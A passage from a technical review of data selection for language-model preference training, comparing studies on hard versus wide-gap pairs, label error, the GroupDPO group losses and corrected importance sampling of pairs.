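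Measuring closeness by the gap from a separate reward model, instead of by the original ratings, gave a length-adjusted win rate of 7.1%, and using embedding distance gave 8.8%. But these runs used a tenth of the main run's learning rate, so they don't show that the original ratings work better. On a Llama model that could already follow instructions, sorting by reward scores and by ratings gave almost the same result (29.0% and 29.5%), compared with 19.5% for DPO.

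### Difficulty or wrong labels?

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* goes further than Pang and colleagues and concludes that developers should drop difficult pairs altogether. It measures difficulty by model margin, using the DPO loss of stand-in models on pairs they were not trained on. The researchers split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and scored each pair with the model trained on the other half. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the losses.

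To show that difficulty is a property of the examples, they tracked 300 test pairs through 40 training runs, covering four models and ten training samples for each. For every pair, they recorded the step after which its margin stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in a very similar order from run to run, and this order correlated with held-out loss at about 0.93. However, a mislabelled pair would also come last every time, because learning from correct labels lowers its margin. The stable order is therefore compatible with either difficult examples or wrong labels.

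Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback gave large gains over ordinary DPO. The table shows win rates in per cent. The label-flipping baseline reversed the labels that a reward model classified as wrong.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO, suspect labels flipped | 15.4 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
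| Mistral 7B | DPO, easiest half (Selective DPO) | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO, suspect labels flipped | 19.1 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO, easiest half (Selective DPO) | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

Selective DPO also sorts the remaining pairs from easy to hard, but in a separate comparison, shuffling them gave about the same results.

The researchers argue that the hard pairs are too difficult for the model to learn, and that most are not mislabeled. In one test, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla-7k, a small and carefully curated dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This test is weaker than it looks, because reversal could only have helped if more than half of the labels had been wrong. If 30% were wrong, for example, reversing them all would make 70% wrong.

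Flipping only the suspect labels is a better test, and its gains of less than one point in the table are evidence against label error as the main cause. But the test relies on the reward model to find the errors, and reward models are least reliable on close pairs. Label error would also explain why the researchers found a larger drop on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled examples, than on Argilla-7k.

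Their best evidence for difficulty comes from varying model size. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-7k, adding pairs from easy to hard, with ten runs for each size. In the fitted curves, the best share of the data to use was 64%, 71% and 81%, respectively. The dataset contains the same wrong labels for every model. If label error alone explained the results, the best share would probably be similar for every size, unless larger models also tolerate errors better.

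Leaving out hard pairs can lower mathematics scores. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Mistral model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The researchers note that many mathematics examples are among the hard ones, and that some correct answers failed only because they were in the wrong format. The Gemma model they tested showed no such loss.

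Pang and colleagues acknowledge that response length may also explain part of the gain in win rate. In their experiment with the Llama model, Selective DPO's raw win rate was nearly twice that of DPO (30.4% against 16.8%), but its length-adjusted win rate was slightly lower (8.9% against 9.4%).

### Selecting pairs with wide margins

Deng and colleagues assume that the judge sees the true gap between two responses plus a random error. They show that this label error makes the fitted scores too close together, an effect they call parameter shrinkage. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the error is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The judge then prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.95$ half of the time and $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ the other half, or 0.61 on average. A model fitted to these labels learns a gap of only 0.45, because $\sigma(0.45) = 0.61$.

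Keeping only pairs with a wide observed gap has the opposite effect. In the example, it would keep the cases where the error was 2, and the model would learn a gap of 3. Deng and colleagues hope that the two distortions roughly cancel, and add that training needs regularisation or early stopping to keep the scores from growing without limit. Their theory doesn't account for pairs that are correctly labelled but hard to learn, so it can't separate difficulty from error.

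Their selection method, BeeS, requires a wide margin from two sources. One is an outside reward model. The other is the implicit reward of a small model, which they first train with DPO on a random sample of the data. They turn each margin into a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is right, then combine the two:

$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If both sources give a probability of 0.75, the combined probability is 0.90. If the reward model gives 0.9 and the small model gives 0.2, it is 0.69. The second pair has a wider reward gap but ranks lower because the small model gives its label a low probability. BeeS therefore tends to remove the pairs that hard-pair mining would choose, even when the judge's confidence in them is fairly high.

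Training Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on the top 10% of UltraFeedback by this measure improved AlpacaEval 2 results by 3 to 8 percentage points over training on the full dataset. When the model generated new responses during training, selecting 25% of the new pairs improved results by about 3%.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the statistics of the loss in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They find that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss measured on a sample is closer to its expected value when the reward differences are large and consistent. Filtering by reward difference improved their reward models, and they report that the finding extends to DPO.

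In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues made the cleanest attempt to remove label error. They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth by definition, and compared wide-gap pairs with narrow-gap ones. Wide-gap pairs still gave better results for both reward models and DPO, most clearly with smaller models. Training on the 20% of pairs with the widest gaps often matched or beat training on the full dataset. Errors in the judge's scores therefore can't fully explain the advantage of wide gaps. Narrow-gap pairs also offer less to learn because both responses are about equally good.

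A softer option is to keep every pair and change its weight. In *GapPO*, Chang, Sun and colleagues multiply each pair's influence by the absolute difference between its two quality scores. A pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 gets a weight of 3.6, twelve times the 0.3 given to a pair scored 3.2 and 2.9. DPO ignores the judge's scores, but it already weights pairs by the model's margin. Chang and colleagues' objection that existing methods give both pairs the same gradient weight is therefore true only when the model margins are equal.

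On UltraFeedback, GapPO beat four other preference losses with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main measure was how often the model ranked the two responses in a pair in the same order as their annotation scores. A method that trains most strongly on the pairs with the widest score differences has a natural advantage on that measure, and better ranking doesn't guarantee better writing.

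### The best response against the worst

If wide reward gaps help, the max-min rule should work better as a developer samples more responses per prompt, because the best response gets better and the worst gets worse. *Finding the Sweet Spot* tests this on four models with 5 to 200 responses per prompt, and the results fluctuated or declined. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 responses, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

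To find out why, the researchers treated the rewards for each prompt as normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (not the logistic function here). From 200 responses, they picked the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with rewards nearest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. These seven responses form 21 possible pairs, and the researchers trained each of the four models on each kind of pair. The table shows length-adjusted win rates for pairs whose preferred response was the highest-scoring one.

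| Rejected response | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| Nearest $\mu + \sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Nearest $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Nearest $\mu - \sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Nearest $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| Lowest | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |

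Rejected responses at $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked best for all four models, but on three of them the results were nearly as good anywhere between $\mu$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$. They fell sharply only when the rejected response was also very good. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 23.8% before preference training, and training it on the best response paired with a rejected one at $\mu + 2\sigma$ barely improved that score.

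The reward gap also explains only part of the results. Three of the 21 combinations have a nominal gap of $2\sigma$. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu$ gave 47.8%, $\mu + \sigma$ against $\mu - \sigma$ gave 43.7%, and $\mu$ against $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave 38.8%. The result therefore rose by nine points as the preferred response improved from $\mu$ to $\mu + 2\sigma$ at the same gap. Doubling the gap to $4\sigma$ while keeping the preferred response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ added only 0.4 points.

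The damage from using the very lowest response is surprising because the two rules choose responses only a few ranks apart. Among 200 responses that follow a bell curve, only four or five score below $\mu - 2\sigma$. The researchers attribute the damage to overfitting. Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six combinations they tracked, but not the best model. The lowest-scoring response may be an outlier, such as a garbled or abandoned answer, that the model can learn to reject without learning anything about ordinary mistakes.

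Their mathematical argument is less convincing. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ rewards grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and they argue that a large gap saturates the logistic loss and leaves little to learn. But the DPO loss contains the model's own margin, not the external reward gap, so a wide reward gap would saturate the loss only if the model already ranked the pair correctly by a wide margin.

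They recommend that developers use the highest-reward response of all $n$ as the preferred response and the lowest-reward of five random responses as the rejected one. With this rule, results generally improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200. They describe the lowest of five as a substitute for $\mu - 2\sigma$, although on a bell curve it would be closer to $\mu - 1.2\sigma$ on average. The difference probably matters little, because the results in the table vary little in that range.

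### Gap and wording together

A reward gap doesn't show how many other things differ between two responses. One may be more accurate but also longer, more cheerful and full of emojis, and training encourages all these traits together. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, divide the reward gap $r_\Delta$ by a measure of total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

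$\sigma$ is the logistic function, $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. In the leap-year group, the pair A and C would probably score highest, because the judge's scores are 6 points apart and the texts differ by one digit.

How much each of the two parts affects the measure depends on the scale of the rewards. Huang and Goyal used a reward model whose average gaps were around 0.03, and at gaps that small the numerator rises in proportion to the gap. With gaps of 6 and 8 points, the numerators would be 0.498 and 0.500, so the measure would depend almost entirely on wording.

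They trained models on many versions of UltraFeedback, with responses from different sources, and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the improvement in AlpacaEval win rate. The correlation was 0.59. It was 0.43 for the reward gap alone, and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. Wider reward gaps went with better results, but the correlation was stronger for similar wording. The datasets also differed in other ways, such as which model wrote the responses, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of either factor.

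In a direct test of DCRM, five responses were sampled per prompt, and the pair with the highest DCRM was chosen instead of the pair with the widest reward gap. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on its own responses, this reduced the average reward gap by 15%, the number of tokens that differed between the two responses by 18%, and the difference in log-probability by 47%. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama 2 7B it stayed at 22.4%, perhaps because that model's responses were already similar.

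In an ablation on Llama 2 7B, removing the reward gap lowered the win rate most, to 14.8%, not far above the untrained model's 12.6%. The win rate was 22.1% without the log-probability term and 24.0% without the token term. Choosing the most similar texts regardless of quality removes the useful differences along with the accidental ones.

One of their comparisons also measures the effect of wrong labels. They paired responses from a Gemma model with responses from a weaker Mistral model and labelled the pairs in two ways. The first used a reward model to judge each pair, and it preferred Gemma's response about 70% of the time. The second always chose Gemma's response, which reversed about 30% of the reward model's labels, always in favour of Gemma's style. Llama 3.2 1B started at 14.2% and scored 20.0% after training on the reward model's labels, but only 10.3% after training on the fixed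 ones. The difference was much smaller for Llama 2 7B, which scored 14.1% with the reward model's labels and 13.3% with the fixed ones.

### Four combinations of gap and margin

These studies use two different quantities, the reward gap and the model margin. The reward gap indicates how reliable the label is and how much better the preferred response is, while the model margin indicates how much the model still has to learn from the pair. Deng and colleagues found that the two are only weakly correlated, and *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* found that reward gaps overlapped heavily between easy, medium and difficult pairs, so all combinations of large or small gap with large or small margin should be common.

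The earlier label-error calculation shows why the combination matters. Suppose a label is 95% reliable when the reward gap is wide and 55% reliable when it is narrow. Consider one pair that a calibrated model ranks against the label by 1.3 and another that it ranks in agreement with the label by 2. Each cell below gives the probability that the label is right, given the model's ranking. The net push is the DPO weight times the difference between the probability that the label is right and the probability that it is wrong.

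| Model margin | Wide reward gap | Narrow reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | Label right 84%, net push +0.53 | Label right 25%, net push −0.39 |
| 2.0 | Label right 99%, net push +0.12 | Label right 90%, net push +0.10 |

When the gap is wide and the margin is negative, the model has probably made a mistake that the judge can clearly detect. DPO should learn most from these pairs, and hard-pair mining needs to find them. The successful experiments with hard negatives mostly use such pairs. For example, Chen and colleagues always used the top-ranked response as the preferred one and removed the second-ranked response before mining, which kept the quality gap from becoming too small.

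When the reward gap is narrow and the margin is negative, the judge's label is uncertain and the model ranks the two responses the other way. Preference training on these pairs will probably do harm on average. Mining by margin alone doesn't separate them from the useful pairs, and Hard Preference Sampling shifts training towards narrow gaps by design because it favours high-reward rejected responses. Imitation, as in MixDPO, is reasonable for these pairs because it doesn't directly lower the rejected response's probability.

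Pairs with a wide gap and a high margin are safe, but a model learns little from them because it already ranks them correctly. BeeS gets good results by selecting such pairs, but it measures the margin on a small model that has already had preference training. The model that developers then train starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so it can still learn a great deal from pairs that are easy for the small model.

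When the reward gap is narrow and the margin is high, the model strongly prefers a response that the judge scores only slightly higher. Training on such a pair produces little gradient and has little benefit. If the model's preference is based on something irrelevant, such as length, more training would strengthen that preference.

This division may also explain why published results seem to conflict. Deng and colleagues trained on the 10% of pairs with the widest margins, Qi and colleagues trained on the 10% with the smallest implicit margins, and both reported gains. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* found that dropping small-margin pairs helped. Selecting by model margin alone takes pairs from both cells of the table's top row. With these invented numbers, training on those pairs helps on average only if more than about 43% of them have a wide gap, so the same selection rule could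 succeed on one dataset and fail on another.

The calculation assumes that the judge and the model make independent errors. If both favour long answers, they will agree on the wrong response, and a wide gap with a high margin will look safer than it is. The calculation also gives every correct label the same value, although the results from Wibisono and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from a wide-gap pair than from a narrow-gap one even when both are labelled correctly.

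None of these studies trained on equal numbers of pairs from all four combinations of gap and margin. Deng and colleagues have already computed both quantities for UltraFeedback, so this comparison would need only four more training runs. If the account here is right, wide-gap pairs with negative margins should give the largest improvement and narrow-gap pairs with negative margins the smallest, even though a margin-based rule would rank both groups as equally hard.

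## Using every pair in the group: the GroupDPO study

Most of the selection rules so far discard responses that the developer has already generated and scored. Leng and colleagues instead trained models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on the whole group of responses. Their group losses usually beat DPO on one random pair per prompt, but the losses that concentrate on hard responses did no better than the other group losses.

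### Four losses for one group

Let $P$ be the preferred responses, $N$ the rejected ones, $u$ the implicit reward, and $\bar u$ an average. The four losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} &= -\log\sigma(\bar u_P - \bar u_N) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{all pairs}} &= \operatorname*{mean}_{i\in P,\;j\in N}\big[-\log\sigma(u_i-u_j)\big] \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}} &= \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} -\log\sigma\Big(u_i-\log\sum_{j\in N}e^{u_j}\Big) \\
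\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} &= -\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{u_i}}{\sum_{k\in P\cup N}e^{u_k}}
\end{aligned}$$

The mean-margin loss depends only on the two averages. The all-pairs loss averages the DPO loss over every pair, much as batch-all does with triplets. The softmax loss is the contrastive loss, averaged over the preferred responses. MPO (multi-preference optimization) divides a fixed total of probability among all the responses, and its loss is low when the preferred ones together hold most of it.

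A response's coefficient is the derivative of the loss with respect to that response's score, and it determines how hard an update pushes the score up or down. For each loss, the table shows how the upward push is divided among the preferred responses and the downward push among the rejected responses, using the eight responses from the worked example.

| Response and implicit reward | Mean margin | All pairs | Softmax | MPO | Hardest pair only |
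|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, 2.0 | 25% | 9% | 14% | 58% | 0% |
| Preferred, 1.2 | 25% | 17% | 22% | 26% | 0% |
| Preferred, 0.4 | 25% | 29% | 29% | 12% | 0% |
| Preferred, −0.5 | 25% | 44% | 35% | 5% | 100% |
| Rejected, 0.8 | 25% | 43% | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Rejected, 0.1 | 25% | 31% | 28% | 28% | 0% |
| Rejected, −0.9 | 25% | 17% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Rejected, −1.6 | 25% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
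| Total push on each side | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

Leng and colleagues describe the softmax loss as smooth hard-negative mining. The term $\log\sum_j e^{u_j}$ is a soft maximum, which is at least the highest rejected score and exceeds it by at most $\log|N|$. Here it is 1.37, while the highest rejected score is 0.8. Tripling all the scores would give the hardest rejected response 89% of the downward push. Multiplying them by ten would give it 99.9%, so the softmax loss would be training every preferred response against the single hardest negative.

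MPO treats the rejected responses the same way but reverses the emphasis among the preferred ones. It gives most of the upward push to the preferred response the model already scores highest and almost none to the hardest positive. This protects MPO from an odd or mislabelled preferred response, but the model also learns little about good answers it currently underrates.

The softmax loss also pushes about twice as hard as the all-pairs loss in this group, an effect similar to that of the $\log N$ term in HPS. Comparing the two losses therefore tests both a stronger push and a greater emphasis on hard negatives.

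### Training on a group without running out of memory

To compute a gradient, a training program normally keeps the intermediate values from every response in memory until it has the loss for the whole group. With 16 long responses, this can exceed the memory of a large processor. Leng and colleagues avoid the problem with two passes:

1. Run each response through the current model and record its score, without keeping the intermediate values.
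2. Use the scores to compute each response's coefficient, $c_i = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial u_i$, and hold it fixed.
3. Run the responses through the model again, one at a time, and compute the gradient of $c_i\,u_i(\theta)$ for each.

By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \sum_i c_i\nabla_\theta u_i$, so these separate gradients add up to the gradient of the group loss. In the example, the all-pairs coefficients are −0.028, −0.051, −0.085 and −0.130 for the preferred responses and 0.126, 0.091, 0.049 and 0.028 for the rejected ones. A gradient descent step raises scores with negative coefficients and lowers scores with positive ones. The coefficients depend on the model's parameters, so the program has to recompute them after each update.

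In tests on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, the extra memory needed for training stayed nearly constant as the groups grew, with a modest increase in time. Expanding the group into separate pairs also saves memory but wastes computation. Eight preferred and eight rejected responses make 64 pairs, so the model would process 128 responses instead of 16.

Hard-pair mining can use the same procedure. After the first pass, the program would set the coefficients of the two selected responses to plus and minus the pair's weight and skip the other 14 responses. Using the pass counts from the worked example, this would take about a third of the compute of the all-pairs loss.

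### The experiments

Leng and colleagues trained three of the models offline, on stored responses. These were Gemma 3 4B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B, which had already been trained to imitate example answers. For each prompt, the researchers collected responses from 16 open models and scored them with a reward model. They put the top eight in the preferred set and the bottom eight in the rejected set, or four in each for the largest model, and then discarded the scores.

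If each of the 16 models supplied one response, the eighth-best counted as preferred and the ninth-best as rejected. Leng and colleagues removed prompts whose scores overlapped at this boundary, but many of the remaining groups probably contain a preferred and a rejected response of nearly equal quality.

The fourth model, Qwen 3 4B, learned online. It generated eight responses to each mathematics problem, and a program sorted them into correct and incorrect sets based on the final answer, so the two sets could differ in size.

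All the preference losses in the table include an extra term that rewards the model for giving preferred responses a high probability. The offline scores are averages over 15 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following (13 for Gemma, whose scores on two competition tests were too low to be useful). The online scores cover six mathematics tests.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen 3 4B, online |
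|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 | – |
| Imitating preferred responses only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 | 43.1 |
| DPO, one random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 | 45.7 |
| DPO, highest reward against lowest | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 | – |
| Mean margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 | 47.6 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 | 47.6 |
| All pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 | 46.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 | 47.3 |

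Leng and colleagues conclude that group losses consistently beat training on single pairs. That holds for the averages of the two Olmo models and for Qwen, but on Gemma no group loss beat the random pair. The gains on the Olmo models are mostly in mathematics. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the all-pairs loss raised the mathematics average by 6.8 points over training on a random pair, but raised the average of the other tests by only 0.5.

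On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.2 after training on random pairs, 29.6 with mean margin, 31.9 with softmax, and 32.1 with either all pairs or MPO. The competition has only 30 questions, so all pairs beat random pairs by about two questions and softmax by a small fraction of one.

Training on only the pair with the highest and lowest rewards gave a score of 32.7 on the same test, higher than any group loss. Across all the tests, this max-min rule closed about 60% of the gap between using a random pair and using all pairs on both Olmo models, with only two responses per prompt. So more than half of the apparent benefit of a group may come from avoiding pairs of similar quality.

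The comparison also doesn't hold compute constant. Every offline method made one pass through the prompts in 1,139 updates, so an update on groups of 16 apparently used eight times as many responses as an update on random pairs. A developer with a fixed budget could instead train on random pairs from more prompts, which did nearly as well in the worked example.

How Leng and colleagues chose which scores to report adds further uncertainty. For each offline run, they reported the better of the final model and the one that had scored best on the mathematics tests during training. This helps methods whose scores fluctuate. On Gemma, the softmax score of 32.8 comes from update 200 of 1,139, and it had fallen to 28.2 by the end of training. They also report no repeated runs, so differences of about one point between group losses may be noise.

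### Does weighting hard negatives help?

Softmax beat all pairs by 1.0 point on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen, but lost by 1.1 and 1.2 points on the Olmo models. Softmax's stronger emphasis on hard negatives therefore showed no general advantage. Mean margin, which ignores hardness within a group, was also competitive. It did best at $\beta = 15$ on the 7-billion-parameter model, but the largest model used only $\beta = 2$, so mean margin's score there may understate what it can do.

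However, the experiments may have varied hardness very little. Leng and colleagues divide each response's log-ratio by its length before multiplying by $\beta$. At $\beta = 2$, the setting behind the softmax results on both Olmo models, a rejected response whose log-ratio is 0.1 per token higher than another's gets only 1.2 times the push, compared with 4.5 times at $\beta = 15$. A low $\beta$ therefore makes the softmax, all-pairs and mean-margin losses distribute their push in much the same way while the log-ratios remain small.

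Raising $\beta$ didn't reveal an advantage for softmax. On the 7-billion-parameter model, softmax scored 1.1 to 2.5 points below the all-pairs method at each of the four values tested, and both did worse as $\beta$ rose. On Gemma, the order varied. Since $\beta$ also affects how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its reference, these runs don't isolate the effect of hardness either.

The online runs have a different limitation. The softmax and all-pairs losses can differ only on problems where at least two of the model's eight answers are wrong, because a single wrong answer leaves only one negative to choose.

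The study does not test training on the hardest pair alone. Its two single-pair baselines use a random pair and the max-min pair, which is usually an easy one. The results are therefore modest evidence against weighting hard negatives more heavily than the all-pairs loss already does, but they do not show whether the hardest pair would beat a random one. The first pass already scores every response, so testing the hardest pair would only require changing the rule for the coefficients.

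### The likelihood term

To prevent likelihood displacement, in which both responses become less probable, Leng and colleagues add the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response, averaged over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \qquad \alpha = 1$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response, and $m$ uses the length-adjusted scores. Ignoring the division by length, the loss pushes the preferred response up by $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha$ and the rejected one down by $\beta\sigma(-m)$. At $\beta = 2$, these pushes are 2 and 1 for a tied pair, and 1.09 and 0.09 when the margin reaches 3. The added term therefore keeps raising the preferred response's probability after the model has learned the comparison and the preference loss has little effect.

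Without this term, all four group losses collapsed. The table shows average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model at $\beta = 2$. The model started at 39.0.

| Loss | Without the term, earlier checkpoint | Without the term, end of training | With the term, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one random pair | 45.8 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Mean margin | 42.2 | 2.1 | 47.8 |
| MPO | 42.7 | 4.5 | 51.2 |
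| All pairs | 45.7 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | 46.1 | 8.8 | 50.0 |

On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the all-pairs model answered 79.0% of questions correctly after 300 updates but only 10.2% at the end of training. Measurements of the implicit rewards support the explanation. Without the term, the scores of preferred responses fell substantially under all four group losses, and adding it prevented most of the fall.

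It is less clear why training on random pairs still worked on this model. A group loss pushes down eight rejected responses per prompt instead of one, so it has more chances to lower the probability of wording that good and bad answers share. Mean margin may be the most vulnerable to this because it keeps pushing down easy negatives while the average margin is small. Hu and colleagues found the same flaw in a recommender's averaged loss.

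The term also makes it harder to tell how much the groups help. Without it, the best offline group checkpoint scored only 0.3 points above the random pair. With it, the group runs could imitate up to eight preferred responses per prompt, while the random-pair run had one. Imitation alone scored just 42.7, so it can't explain the whole gain, but it might explain part of it. A run that imitated all eight preferred responses but compared only one pair would show how much the additional comparisons contribute. Online, three of the four group losses beat the random pair by more than two points even without the term, which suggests that the comparisons do matter.

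A developer who mines hard pairs can sensibly add the likelihood term to guard against falling probabilities, but the term makes one kind of label error more harmful. If the hardest positive is really a bad answer, the term trains the model to imitate it, with a weight that doesn't shrink as the margin grows.

### Sampling hard pairs with a correction

A random pair has the same average gradient as all the pairs in its group. Leng and colleagues use this fact to explain why groups help. Let $g_{\text{pair}}$ be the gradient from a random pair, $g_{\text{all}}$ the gradient from all pairs in the same group, and $\mu$ their shared average over prompts. Then

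$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g_{\text{pair}}-\mu\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert g_{\text{all}}-\mu\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{all}}\rVert^2$$

The last term is the variance from picking one pair arbitrarily, and using every pair removes it. The equation doesn't apply to mining because the hardest pair has a different average gradient.

It is possible to favour hard pairs and still keep the all-pairs average. Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026), in *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization*, borrow a method from survey statistics that makes the correction ANCE leaves out: they divide each sampled pair's loss by its probability of selection. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss of a pair, $\pi_{ij}$ its probability of selection, $S$ the sample and $M$ the total number of pairs, the estimate of the mean loss is

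$$\widehat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\frac{\ell_{ij}}{\pi_{ij}}$$

The average is right for any probabilities above zero, so a developer can choose them to reduce the variance.

The 16 pairs in the example have a mean loss of 0.417. A single pair drawn uniformly gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.41, nearly as large as the mean. If the probability of drawing a pair is instead proportional to its loss, the hardest pair, with a loss of 1.54, has a 23% chance of selection, and the easiest, with a loss of 0.027, has 0.4%. Dividing the drawn pair's loss by 16 times its selection probability then gives exactly 0.417, whichever pair is drawn.

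Corrected draws also make the gradient steadier. A pair's gradient weight ranges from 0.21 to 0.41, compared with 0.03 to 0.79 under uniform draws, and the average remains 0.29. On the signal-to-noise measure from the worked example, one corrected pair scores 0.48, close to the hardest pair's 0.50 and well above the random pair's 0.32. The hardest pair also keeps its one-sixteenth share of the objective, so a wrong label on it does no more damage on average than under the all-pairs loss.

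A developer has to choose the sampling probabilities before computing the losses. Davy and colleagues prove that, when each pair is selected independently, the best probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\ell^2 \mid W_i, W_j]}$, where $W$ is the available information about each item that takes little compute to obtain. They measured how much this information reduces the variance of the estimated mean loss. "Random size" means that each pair is included in the sample independently of the others.

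| Data | Correlation between cheap information and loss | Variance reduction over uniform pairs, random size | Variance reduction over uniform pairs, fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, few important pairs | 0.97 | 64 times | 105 times |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 0.51 | 3.1 times | 3.8 times |
| Cora (links between papers) | 0.36 | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.16 | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |

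The synthetic data suit the method unusually well because 0.9% of the pairs account for 93% of the total loss. A two- to fourfold reduction is a more realistic expectation.

Davy and colleagues also compared sampling pairs uniformly with the common practice of sampling items and using every pair among them. For the same number of pairs, sampling pairs uniformly had 9 to 77 times less variance. That advantage may not carry over to language models, where most of the computation goes into processing responses. Eight pairs with no responses in common require 16 responses, which could supply 64 pairs under the two-pass method.

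Davy and colleagues' training experiments include an uncorrected rule much like hard-pair mining. In each epoch, they drew 200,000 random candidate pairs and trained on those with the highest loss under the current model, as few as 2,000 of them. On Cora and the face images, the loss over all pairs levelled off under this rule, while corrected sampling and uniform sampling both approached the result of full training. They attribute the difference to the uncorrected selection bias. The loss curves alone don't establish that cause, because a rule that trains on the largest losses is not designed to minimise the mean loss.

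Their accuracy results on faces are better evidence. When they set the probabilities using the loss on pretrained embeddings, corrected sampling was more stable and more accurate than the hardest-pairs rule, and less likely to accept an impostor. Both methods favoured high-loss pairs, but the corrected one also drew them at random and used fixed scores, and these differences may explain part of the improvement.

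An unbiased gradient isn't always better, as the example with 1,000 labels showed. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on reinforcement learning, reports a smaller total gradient error without the correction than with it. This result needs independent confirmation.

Corrected sampling is vulnerable to outdated scores. The easiest pair in the example is so unlikely to be selected that the correction multiplies its gradient by 15. If the model has started ranking that pair wrongly by 1.3 since it was scored, the pair's weight would be about 12 instead of 0.79. Giving every pair a minimum chance of selection limits this problem.

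Strict mining gives 15 of the 16 pairs no chance of selection, so no correction can turn it into an estimate of the all-pairs loss. MC-PO gives every rejected response some chance, so a developer could divide each sampled loss by the known probability of selecting that response. This would remove MC-PO's emphasis on hard negatives from the average gradient, leaving only the possible reduction in variance. Running MC-PO with and without the division would therefore show whether its gains come from steadier updates or from giving hard responses more influence.

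## What has been measured about training variance

Steadier updates would mean lower gradient variance. Papers on preference learning also use "variance" for three other quantities.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Does mining change it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient variance | Freeze the model, draw many batches and compare their gradients | Yes, because it changes which pairs enter a batch |
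| Seed variance | Repeat the whole training run with new random seeds and compare final scores | No, only through its effects on training |
| Preference variance | Compare all responses to one prompt and see how far the preference probabilities vary | No, because the group of responses stays the same |
| Margin variance | Compute the model margin of every pair in a batch | Yes, because it keeps only the smallest margin in each group |

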